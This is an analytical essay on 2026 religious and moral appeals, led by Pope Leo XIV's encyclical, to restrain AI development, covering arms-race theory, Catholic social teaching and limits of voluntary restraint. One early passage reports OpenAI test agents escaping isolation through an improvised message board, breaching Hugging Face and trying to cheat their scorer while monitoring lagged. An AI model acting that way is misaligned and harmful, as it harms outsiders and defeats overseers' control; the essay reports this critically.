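# Religious and moral appeals to restrain AI in an arms race, and the limits of voluntary corporate restraint

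## Who is asking for restraint, and what race do they want slowed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that takes people judgement or skill, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. A handful of companies, most of them American, train the most capable systems. These frontier developers compete with one another, and the US government treats their progress as part of a wider contest with China. During 2026 the pope, AI researchers and the heads of several frontier developers asked for the work to slow down or for governments to regulate it. They argued on moral grounds, and none of them could make the others comply.

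### The appeals of 2026

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical and the first by any pope to deal at length with AI. An encyclical is a letter setting out Church teaching, and is among the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. Leo addressed this one to everyone, not only to the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, according to Arms Control Today's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026). At the presentation he said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared the task to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament.

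Two months later, an accident provided a concrete example of what such warnings described. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. The models ran as agents, using software tools to pursue a task over many steps, and OpenAI intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents instead improvised a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated on OpenAI's premises with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,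 Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Most of the agents were apparently looking for clues to how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, although one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's own technical report showed that it had missed several warning signs before the breach and failed to act on them. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". The outside investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response.

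In September, people inside the AI industry raised the alarm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports what followed. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent with neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These are personal judgements that nobody has a method for checking, but they came from people who work on the systems. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide effort to slow the pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly agreed. By then, some companies had paused parts of their own work.

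Washington was mostly unmoved. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and said that whoever wins with AI wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries can "self-regulate" and that a rush to regulate would lose the race to China. Vice President JD Vance put the burden back on the companies, saying that anyone building Frankenstein should stop. A *National Review* editorial was more suspicious, arguing that Amodei and Altman are at the top of the industry and would benefit from regulation that freezes the present order. That suspicion is reasonable as far as motives go, but it does not apply to Coxon, who had left, or to the Pope, who does not sell AI.

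### Two races

Johnson and Amodei were both talking about a race, but between different competitors. Companies compete for customers, investors' money and the few people who can build frontier systems, while states compete for military and economic power. A measure that slows one race may have no effect on the other, and companies and states also give different reasons for not slowing down.

Money is the easiest part of the company race to measure. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the capital spending (money for long-lived assets, here largely data centres and their equipment) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four firms expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. A Reuters analysis, reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), adds Oracle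 and finds that the five firms' capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That exceeded the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses brought in, the first such shortfall since 2011. Neither count covers OpenAI or Anthropic, and both include some spending unrelated to AI. Still, a firm that has spent its cash on data centres needs customers for them soon, and a pause costs it more than it would have two years earlier.

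The best figures on the race between states are American, but they are mostly budget requests, so they show how fast the administration wanted to move more than how fast the country did. The U.S. government asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, a rise of 44 percent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) found that this included $54.6 billion for a little-known office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. The administration also wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Congress has been much less willing to provide the money. The Senate committee's bill contains an additional $3 billion for the office, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Ahead of a budget deadline of 11 December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says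 $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that a separate $350 billion bill, meant to fund the infrastructure and most of the drone spending, appeared to have reached a dead end.

Some sources suggest that only the American side is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. In 2024, by contrast, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats the US–China race as largely a fiction and describes the actual race to AGI as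 one mainly between American companies.

That probably understates the Chinese side. In National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the 'AI Arms Race'?*, Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who has advised the Vatican on AI, describes the Chinese government as unwilling to cooperate on limits. The same article places China only months behind. A country can compete hard in AI without staking everything on superintelligence. But the distinction matters for anyone who asks for restraint, because American politicians use the race between states as a reason to leave the race between companies alone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines this use and argues that talk of an arms race makes regulators at home less ambitious and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. Johnson's reply in September closely fits this pattern.

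### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scholars of international relations have a stricter idea of an arms race than politicians do. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, used it to attack the popular phrase in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He started from a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979. For Wallace, an arms race requires

- abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time,
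- pressure from the rivalry itself, and not from domestic causes, as the source of that growth, and
- countries of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.

According to Wallace, military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race the growth rate passes 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

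Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably meet the condition about comparable, interdependent rivals, but he argued that they don't meet the one about spending. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Private investment was far larger, but most of it had nothing to do with weapons, so counting it would make "arms" a worse description. His second objection was that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, so a country that adopts it across its economy is not stockpiling weapons.

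Scharre's argument about spending is weaker than it was in 2021 but not refuted, and his point about general-purpose technology is unaffected. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he still put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", won by the organisation that learns to use the technology. The 2027 defence request included $102.5 billion in the separate bill for drones, autonomous systems and AI infrastructure. That is about 7 percent of the whole request, though much of a drone budget buys airframes rather than AI. The 44 percent rise in the total is also well beyond Wallace's threshold, but his test applies to money that at least two countries actually spend, and Congress has not granted this money.

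Other writers keep the term "arms race" but apply it more broadly. *The Algorithms of August*, on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS (2018), starts from the same comparison with electricity and concludes that there will be many AI arms races rather than a single military one. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, regard arms-race dynamics as already observable. They expect smaller wars to speed up these dynamics by letting armies try out AI in battle and others copy what works.

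Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. This can happen even if neither side wants a contest. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, its rival feels slow and does the same, and both may end up with forces that move too quickly for their commanders to control. Believing in a race can also do damage, because it tempts people to skip tests. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 American service members. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to AGI, none of which depends on whether spending passes Wallace's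 threshold: a rival may win, the fear of losing may start a war, and the winner may lose control of what it has built.

In public debate, "arms race" means any competition, including between companies, in which each side builds up its power because the other does. This loose sense is more useful for studying moral appeals, because Leo and Amodei want people to break this cycle of mutual buildup, whatever the level of defence spending.

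### Who can enforce restraint

A *moral appeal* is a public call to act or refrain on grounds of right and wrong, made without the power to compel. A company that ignores Leo's encyclical, which is one such appeal, may lose some goodwill, but nobody can fine it. A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise about its own conduct, which no law enforces and which the company can change by itself. Amodei made one when he said he would bring in outside monitors, and only Anthropic could hold itself to it. Johnson's "self-regulation" is also a voluntary commitment, despite its name. *Regulation* means rules that a state makes and can back with penalties. Senator John Kennedy's proposal to require companies to build a "kill switch" into their models would become regulation only if Congress passed it.

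The three often occur together. Amodei appealed to his competitors and made a promise of his own in the same week. An appeal cannot compel anyone, but it may persuade a legislature to require restraint.

States have no legislature of that kind above them. Scharre illustrates this with stock exchanges, where automated trading can make prices collapse suddenly. Regulators impose "circuit breakers", which halt trading for everybody at once, so no trader loses by stopping. Countries have no such regulator and must arrange any halt among themselves. They can sign a binding instrument, which creates legal duties for the states that join it, but a state that dislikes the terms can stay out.

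The Catholic Church differs from most bodies that issue moral appeals because its central government, the Holy See, joins treaties and has its own diplomatic corps, as a state does. It also has permanent observer status at the United Nations, so it can put its case to governments as a participant in their negotiations. Supporters see it as a possible mediator. Green notes that it has no investments in AI to protect. Will Jones, who leads work with religious groups at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, points to the Church's earlier efforts against nuclear proliferation and human cloning.

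The doubts are at least as strong. Leo offered the Vatican as neutral ground for talks between Russia and Ukraine but later said that the Holy See lacked the political leverage to bring them to the table. Its relations with Beijing are poor, partly because of disputes over the appointment of bishops. Victor Gaetan, who writes on Vatican diplomacy, told the National Catholic Register that he saw no evidence that either the United States or China was interested in negotiated restraint. The Holy See's diplomatic standing gets it a hearing but gives it nothing to trade and no way to punish a state that withdraws.

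How much to expect from these appeals depends on three questions. The first is whether the moral argument for regulation holds, including against the reply that a country which slows down may hand the future to a worse one. The second is whether companies can restrain themselves while their competitors carry on. The third is what governments did after clergy, scientists and campaigners pleaded for restraint in earlier arms races, since that history is the closest thing to a test.

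## How does the common good become an argument for state regulation?

Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of doctrine on society and the economy, defines the common good and holds that the state exists to secure it. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) bases his case for regulating AI on that claim about the state. He also borrows from an argument about wages that an earlier pope made in 1891.

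### A wage that both sides accepted

Catholic social teaching is usually dated to *Rerum Novarum* ("of new things"), Pope Leo XIII's encyclical on factory workers. Leo addressed the view, held by many employers, that wages are a matter of free agreement, so an employer who pays the agreed wage has met every obligation of justice, and the state should step in only if someone breaks the contract.

Leo XIII granted that a man's labour belongs to him and that, if nothing else mattered, he could sell it for as little as he liked. But most people, he argued, must also work to stay alive. Everyone has a duty to preserve their own life, and therefore a right to whatever this requires, which a poor man can get only through wages. Whatever a worker and his employer agree, then, the wage must be enough to support a worker who lives frugally. A worker who accepts less out of necessity, or for fear of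 something worse, is a victim of "force and injustice" even though he agreed to it.

He preferred to leave wages and hours to workers' associations or similar boards, with the state's protection available if needed. More generally, he held that public authority must step in when the general interest, or one class of people, faces a harm that nothing else can prevent, and that the law should go no further than the remedy requires. Two ideas from 1891 return in the argument about AI: an arrangement can be unjust even if people agree to it, and the state's duty to intervene depends on whether anyone else can prevent the harm.

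Leo XIV deliberately linked his encyclical to *Rerum Novarum* by signing it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of the earlier text. In his address at the *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he described a transformation "of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences". The parallel works best for people with little bargaining power, such as a job applicant who has to accept automated screening to be considered. It works less well for people whom AI affects without any agreement, such as civilians within range of an autonomous weapon, because a theory of fair bargains doesn't fully address their situation.

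### What the common good means

The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of the world's Catholic bishops, issued *Gaudium et Spes* in 1965. Paragraph 26 defines the common good as the sum of the social conditions that allow groups and their individual members to reach their own fulfilment more fully and more easily. Peace, working courts and reliable public information are such conditions.

The common good differs from total welfare. A technology that made a country much richer on average, while shutting a tenth of its people out of work and public life, would raise the total but still damage the common good. The bishops also held that political authority exists to serve the common good, which turns a moral idea into a demand on governments.

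Catholic teaching also holds that the earth's resources are meant for everyone, a principle called the *universal destination of goods*. Private property is legitimate, but owners hold it subject to that purpose. Leo extends this principle to AI. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026), he asked governments not to leave the ownership of AI data solely in private hands.

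Pope John Paul II described solidarity in 1987 as a firm commitment to the common good, because all are responsible for all. This responsibility extends across borders, so a government that regulates AI for the sake of its own citizens also has obligations to people abroad affected by its companies' systems.

*Subsidiarity* limits what governments may take on. A higher authority should act only where smaller bodies cannot do the task, and should then support them. Pope Pius XI gave the classic statement in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), calling it an injustice for a larger association to take over what smaller ones can do. Catholic teaching therefore has no general preference for a big state or a small one, and anyone making a Catholic argument for regulation has to show that smaller bodies would fail.

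### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo spreads his reasoning over nearly 43,000 words. Put in order, his argument for regulation runs roughly as follows.

1. The state exists to secure the common good.
2. AI now shapes the conditions of people's lives, including their access to work, health care and security.
3. An AI system embodies choices that its designers made, so it is not a neutral tool.
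4. A small number of private companies make most of these choices, and they hold much of the data and computing power behind them.
5. Neither ethical principles in the abstract nor a company's own efforts to give its systems good values make that company answerable to the people it affects.
6. No body smaller than the state can make it answerable.
7. Where smaller bodies cannot protect the common good, the state must.

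Therefore states must regulate AI, and they must be able to slow it down.

The point about design is in paragraph 104. Developers decide which data a system learns from, what counts as success and which mistakes they will tolerate. Suppose a company trains a hiring program on its past promotion records. If the company rarely promoted women, the program may learn to rank women lower, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. At the presentation, Leo XIV said he had heard of algorithms that block people's access to health care, employment and security because the data behind them are prejudiced.

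Leo XIV writes in paragraph 5 that states used to direct most innovation, but that the "main drivers" today are private parties, often transnational, with more resources than many governments. In paragraphs 108 and 109 he turns to the concentration of data and computing. Spending on data centres supports his claim about private power. The four biggest spenders planned to invest more in 2026 than most governments spend on everything. If companies can outspend governments, then a trade union or a town has little chance of holding them to account without help from the law, and this is the best support for the sixth premise.

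Still, wealth doesn't put a company beyond the law. Aleteia's *Leo XIV warns decisions “are being entrusted to machines”* (2026) reports a speech to scholars of public administration on 28 August, in which Leo speaks of AI tools in the hands of large companies "which the State struggles to control". That describes two different situations. A small country may have no power over a foreign developer unless other states act with it. The United States has ample legal power over companies on its own soil but has mostly chosen not to use it, and doing so would take a majority in Congress.

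The fifth premise is aimed most directly at the AI industry. Engineers use *alignment* to mean making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its developers intend. In paragraph 107 Leo objects that alignment is not enough if only a few people decide what to align the system with. Even if the engineering worked perfectly, the system would then carry out values that the public had no say in choosing. In paragraph 106 he adds that discussing ethics "in the abstract" is not enough either. A company can endorse fairness and dignity without changing its product.

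Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this premise some support. He said at the presentation that every frontier lab, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and that firms like his need outside scrutiny. A company that presents itself as careful risks little by admitting this, but the admission is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public can rely on developers' good intentions alone.

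### What Leo wants governments to slow down

Leo asks for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do not give up their responsibility. He wants political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". The Spokesman-Review presented this as a call to slow AI development, and reported that he also wants less intense competition between AI companies.

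In another, more limited sentence of the encyclical, which he repeated in his August speech, Leo defends "a slowdown in the adoption of AI", meaning its use by hospitals, employers, armies and others. The researchers who raised the alarm in September were worried instead about the training of ever more capable models. A government could slow adoption by requiring human review of automated benefit decisions without delaying the next frontier model. It could also limit the computing power used for training and leave hospitals free to use existing systems. Leo's premises about work, health care and prejudice mostly support slower adoption. His premises about concentrated power also support limits on developers, but they don't settle how fast development should go.

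Leo's word "disarm", which he explained in paragraph 110 and again at the presentation, covers more than weapons. To disarm AI is to free it "from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", not to dismantle it. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which should serve everyone, and told his audience not to fear AI. Disarmament in this sense means changing what people build AI for and who answers for it, and no treaty could do all of that. Leo accepts this, writing in paragraph 5 that the issue "is not limited to regulation". In a later address, which Interris' *Leone XIV* reproduces, he told the Vatican's office for interreligious dialogue that political agreements alone cannot achieve "integral disarmament", which also requires people to change their hearts, minds and language.

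Pope Leo is much stricter about actual weapons in paragraphs 197 to 200, where he writes that "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable." International Business Times UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026) summarises his reasons. When an algorithm chooses a target, it becomes unclear who is responsible for the death, and the pressure to act faster leaves people less time to judge something they can't undo. Evidence that a weapon hits fewer civilians than human soldiers do would not answer these objections. He therefore wants designers, commanders and users to remain accountable, and people to keep meaningful control over lethal force. He also calls the theory of just war "now outdated".

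The seven premises don't fit the weapons case well, because they are about private companies that escape state control, and the buyers of autonomous weapons are state armies. The state is supposed to guard the common good, but here it is one of the competitors. Leo criticises the "supposed political realism" under which governments have no choice, but his argument also requires an authority above individual states or an agreement between them.

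### From principles to institutions

Leo's predecessor, Francis, had already placed the duty on politicians. In June 2024 he became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. One of his examples was software that helps judges decide whether to grant a prisoner home confinement. It predicts whether the prisoner will offend again from data that may include ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis argued that a human being can change in ways that such records don't capture. He asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons. He concluded that everyone should use AI well, but that it is up to politics to create the conditions that make good use possible.

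Two Vatican offices, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, developed the point in *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), a note on the relation between artificial and human intelligence. They warned that a few powerful companies control the main applications of AI, and they wanted regulation to hold every legal entity accountable for its use of AI and the consequences. The note is more specific than the G7 speech about who must answer for what, but it carries less authority than an encyclical.

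By autumn 2026 Leo had turned to the question of who would enforce such rules. On 30 October he spoke to AI researchers at a meeting held by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, and the Future of Life Institute. In the speech, quoted in Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026), he said that people know the direction to take but are not doing enough to advance. According to Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*, he called it "most urgent" to identify international institutions that can put the known principles into practice. These institutions would need shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability mechanisms, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy if those decisions harmed them.

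Pope Leo XIV's concern for accountability runs through the rest of the speech. Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială* reports that he warned against giving AI systems legal personality because it would blur human responsibility and leave the victim of a wrong decision facing an impersonal entity. He gave two examples of decisions that reduce a person to a piece of data: placing someone on a target list and entering someone in a border control database. He said the future of AI is not fixed, and UNN's *Machines are tools* quotes him as saying that people are responsible for "rejecting its application" when necessary. He also urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

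Over these two years, the popes and their offices became steadily more specific about what regulation should do but made less progress on who should regulate. In the Associated Press account, Leo asked for suitable international institutions to be found but did not propose one.

### The secular argument from harm

People can reach much the same conclusion without Catholic premises. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Applied to AI, the argument is that the state may restrict frontier development because it exposes people to serious harm without their consent.

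Economists expect developers not to solve the problem unprompted, because people who profit from an activity do too much of it when part of the cost falls on outsiders (an *externality*). A company that skips a month of safety testing gains a month of sales but bears only part of the expected damage. Lawsuits can correct this afterwards by making the company pay, but they fail when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, so the largest risks need rules beforehand. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a small example of a cost falling on an outsider, since Hugging Face had not agreed to any part of OpenAI's test.

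Mill's harm principle and the common-good argument both support testing, outside oversight and liability, but they differ over people who consent. A lonely adult may choose to spend most evenings talking to an AI companion, and a warehouse worker may accept constant monitoring by software because no other employer is hiring. If these choices harm nobody else, Mill's principle gives the state little reason to interfere. By the reasoning of *Rerum Novarum*, the worker's consent doesn't settle whether the state should intervene, because she gave it out of necessity. The common good could also justify regulating AI companions if they make it harder for people to form the relationships they need to flourish.

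Someone who objects to concentrated power because of harm has to point to an injury or a risk of one, whereas Leo objects whenever a few companies hold the means of shaping everyone's life, however well they behave. Some secular philosophers agree with him on this. Philip Pettit, for example, holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do.

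The most practical difference is that the argument from harm depends on how likely a catastrophe is. It gives somebody who puts the risk of extinction as high as Marcus Williams does reason to stop almost everything, but gives no such reason to somebody who agrees with Trump that the danger is a hoax. Leo takes the warnings seriously and told reporters in September that they were not "fake news", but most of his premises would stand if the risk of extinction were zero. His argument is therefore less vulnerable to disputes about the risk, but also less useful for deciding how much to slow down. An economist can at least try to weigh the damage a month's delay might prevent against the harm to patients who would have to wait longer for a new drug, whereas the definition in *Gaudium et Spes* provides no unit for that comparison.

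### Does subsidiarity count against a central regulator?

A Catholic critic can object to Leo's case for regulation by citing subsidiarity, a principle he himself accepts. Engineers inside a company know its systems far better than officials do. Professional bodies can set rules for doctors or lawyers who use AI, insurers can refuse to cover reckless firms, and a single US state can try out a law before the country adopts it. Leo XIII preferred boards and associations to direct action by the state. On this view, a national AI regulator, and even more so an international one, would take over work that smaller bodies can do, which Pius XI called an injustice.

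Subsidiarity can support state regulation because it leaves a task to smaller bodies only if they are able to do it. A medical association can tell doctors not to rely on a chatbot's diagnosis, but it cannot stop a developer from running a dangerous test. Pius XI wanted to protect small communities and associations from larger bodies that absorb their work. A company that can outspend most governments is not small in that sense, and in the same encyclical he attacked the "economic dictatorship" of a few people who controlled capital.

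This reply works only for tasks that smaller bodies can't do. Checking frontier models before release and limiting autonomous weapons are probably such tasks. Deciding how a school uses AI in lessons is not, and a ministry that wrote one rule for every classroom would go against subsidiarity. The principle therefore supports several layers of regulation, with the central layer confined to the largest risks. In Rev's *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, a transcript of remarks on the encyclical, a speaker summarises the popes as teaching that power must be transparent and accountable, and "exercised at multiple social levels".

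By the same test, dangers that cross borders should be handled by an international body, which mostly doesn't exist. Pope John XXIII wrote in *Pacem in Terris* (1963) that worldwide problems need a public authority with worldwide reach. States have created no such authority for AI. Catholics can use the principle to decide at what level someone should act, but it doesn't settle what a single country should do while nobody at that level can.

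### Whose idea of the good?

People disagree, often reasonably, about God and about what makes a life go well. The American philosopher John Rawls concluded in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens who use state power over one another on fundamental matters owe each other reasons that all could reasonably accept, whatever their religion. He called this *public reason*. Leo XIV writes that "the mystery of humanity" becomes clear only in Christ, but a Hindu or an atheist can hardly accept a law for that reason.

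Leo himself offered one answer in June 2025, when he recommended natural law, the tradition, older than Christianity, of finding moral truths by reasoning about human nature, to legislators from 68 countries. Interaksyon's *Pope tells politicians that AI should serve human beings, not replace them* (2025) quotes him as calling it "an element that unites everyone". That is too optimistic. Natural law arguments have not united people in the disputes over abortion, euthanasia and same-sex marriage, where the same report notes they have been prominent.

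Rawls's own later work provides a better reply. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he allowed citizens to bring religious arguments into politics at any time, provided that they also offer properly public reasons in due course. He listed Catholic views of the common good and solidarity among the acceptable forms of public reason, as long as people express them in terms of political values. The argument for regulating AI passes this test fairly easily. It combines the factual claim that designers build choices into their systems with a political value that believers and atheists share, that people should be able to challenge decisions which deprive them of a job or a hospital bed. Rawls also meant his strictest demands for questions of constitutional principle and basic justice, and a rule on testing models before release usually doesn't raise either kind of question.

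Some of the encyclical's arguments cannot be restated in secular terms as grounds for law. Leo criticises transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of human nature, and contrasts it with the Christian idea of grace. A legislature could not fairly ban brain implants for that reason. Cases are harder when the law has to take some view of what is good for people, such as whether a society in which machines do most of the work would be a liberation or a loss. Leo regards work as part of human dignity, but other citizens would happily give theirs up, and no neutral definition of the common good settles the disagreement.

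### Regulators are few as well

If it is wrong for a few engineers to choose the values of a system that billions of people use, it seems odd to give that choice to a few officials. Officials know less about the technology, and companies may win them over with information, access and future jobs. Even if Amodei and Altman are sincere, regulation could also entrench the leading companies, as the *National Review* suspected, because rich companies can afford costly testing more easily than new ones can.

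Leo's answer has to be that accountability matters more than the number of people who decide. Voters can remove a legislator, a court can strike down a regulator's decision, and a public agency usually has to publish its reasons. People outside an AI company have no comparable means of changing what its board decides. Leo's October conditions reflect this difference by requiring that outsiders be able to examine a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy. He also said at his presentation that the Church has no technical answers, so he leaves the design of the rules to experts.

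The answer, however, lets him defend only regulators who meet those conditions, and many would not. An authoritarian government that licenses AI models in secret is no more answerable than a company, and it can use police to enforce its decisions. Democratic governments have a conflict of interest when they buy AI for their armies while also judging whether it is safe. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, told the United Nations in September that control of these tools "must not remain in the hands of a select few". That principle applies to defence ministries as much as to companies. An international agency would be even further from voters, so its founding treaty would have to include a right to challenge its decisions, and the states now competing over AI would have to accept that provision.

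## What do other religious and moral appeals ask for?

Leo XIV wants governments to be able to slow AI down. Many religious leaders and campaigners who share his worries ask for much less, and a few ask for more. The mildest texts set out ethical principles for people to follow voluntarily. Others call for laws or for limits on weapons, and the strongest would prohibit superintelligence.

### Principles without penalties

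Some religious bodies address only their own members. *No machine bears the image of God* (Yaffee, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Alabama Baptists' mission board reminded believers that AI is a tool that doesn't supersede faith in God. The National Council of Churches, which brings together 37 US denominations, approved four statements in October, none of them on AI. The council held a breakfast roundtable on AI and planned a longer meeting in early 2027 to decide what guidance to give (Episcopal News Service, *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues*, 2026). Even after that summer's incidents, not every large church body treated AI as urgent.

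The best-known principles for developers are in the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020 and signed with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023. In July 2024, representatives of eleven religions met in Hiroshima to commit themselves to the document, according to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* lists Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís among them. A company that signs the Rome Call makes only a voluntary commitment, and the signature of a religious leader who doesn't develop AI is closer to an endorsement.

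On 23 October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders met in Rome and signed a Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, which Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* describes. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), an American body whose president, Walter Kim, signed it, has also referred to this statement as the Rome Call, causing some confusion with the other text of that name. The statement has five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. Signers reaffirmed them in Athens in 2026, and Kim said they had provided "a shared moral vocabulary", according to the NAE's *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*.

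A shared vocabulary is somewhat useful because critics can quote a company's own promises back to it. But developers already want to sell accurate and secure products, so those two principles rarely require them to give up anything. Dignity could require them to give up a great deal, but only if someone specifies what it rules out.

### Asking for laws

In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump. They wanted rapid development of AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but not of autonomous machines, smarter than humans, that nobody knows how to control. This distinction would matter a great deal if it were enforced, but the pastors proposed no law and left enforcement up to the President. They suggested an advisory council to consider what AI should do.

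America's Catholic bishops went further a month later. The USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025) calls on Congress to include a regulatory framework in its response to AI. Blaze Media's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) adds that the bishops wanted human oversight of employment decisions and weapons systems, protection for children online, and public accountability when government uses AI. The bishops set up a task force on AI in September 2026, just after about 30 of them met for two and a half hours with technology experts from four companies. More than a dozen went from that meeting to lobby Congress.

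Evangelical leaders made a narrower request in the National Association of Evangelicals' (NAE) *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*, which urged Congress to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Removing it would protect states' power to regulate AI without specifying what rules they should adopt. The NAE followed with a policy statement on AI in autumn 2026. A *Wall Street Journal* column by Tim Higgins, which Mint republished, cites the statement alongside a Presbyterian summit and Leo's encyclical as evidence that Christians want to shape AI early.

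Outside the United States, the World Council of Churches, whose members include most Eastern Orthodox churches, called on governments to regulate AI in 2023. Jewish individuals as well as institutions have also called for regulation. In eJewishPhilanthropy's *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, Rabbi Max Hollander complains that Jewish discussion has focused on what makes humans special and on practical uses of AI. He wants Jews to press officials for regulation and to make AI central to how they vote.

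### Limits on weapons

Religious campaigns against autonomous weapons began well before ChatGPT. In 2014, the Dutch peace organisation PAX collected signatures from religious leaders in support of a ban. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement with roots in Japan, joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The most prominent appeal of 2026 was about nuclear weapons instead.

Two groups that work to prevent nuclear war, one of physicians and one of Nobel laureates, initiated an assembly that the Vatican hosted in July (IPPNW, *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counted more than 200 participants, including religious leaders, nuclear experts and people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They issued the Rome Declaration on 16 July, but it isn't clear how many signed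 it. Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reported that over a dozen Nobel laureates did, while Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* gives more than 200 signers, which is about the attendance reported elsewhere.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Its signers hold that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch, and they want states to negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

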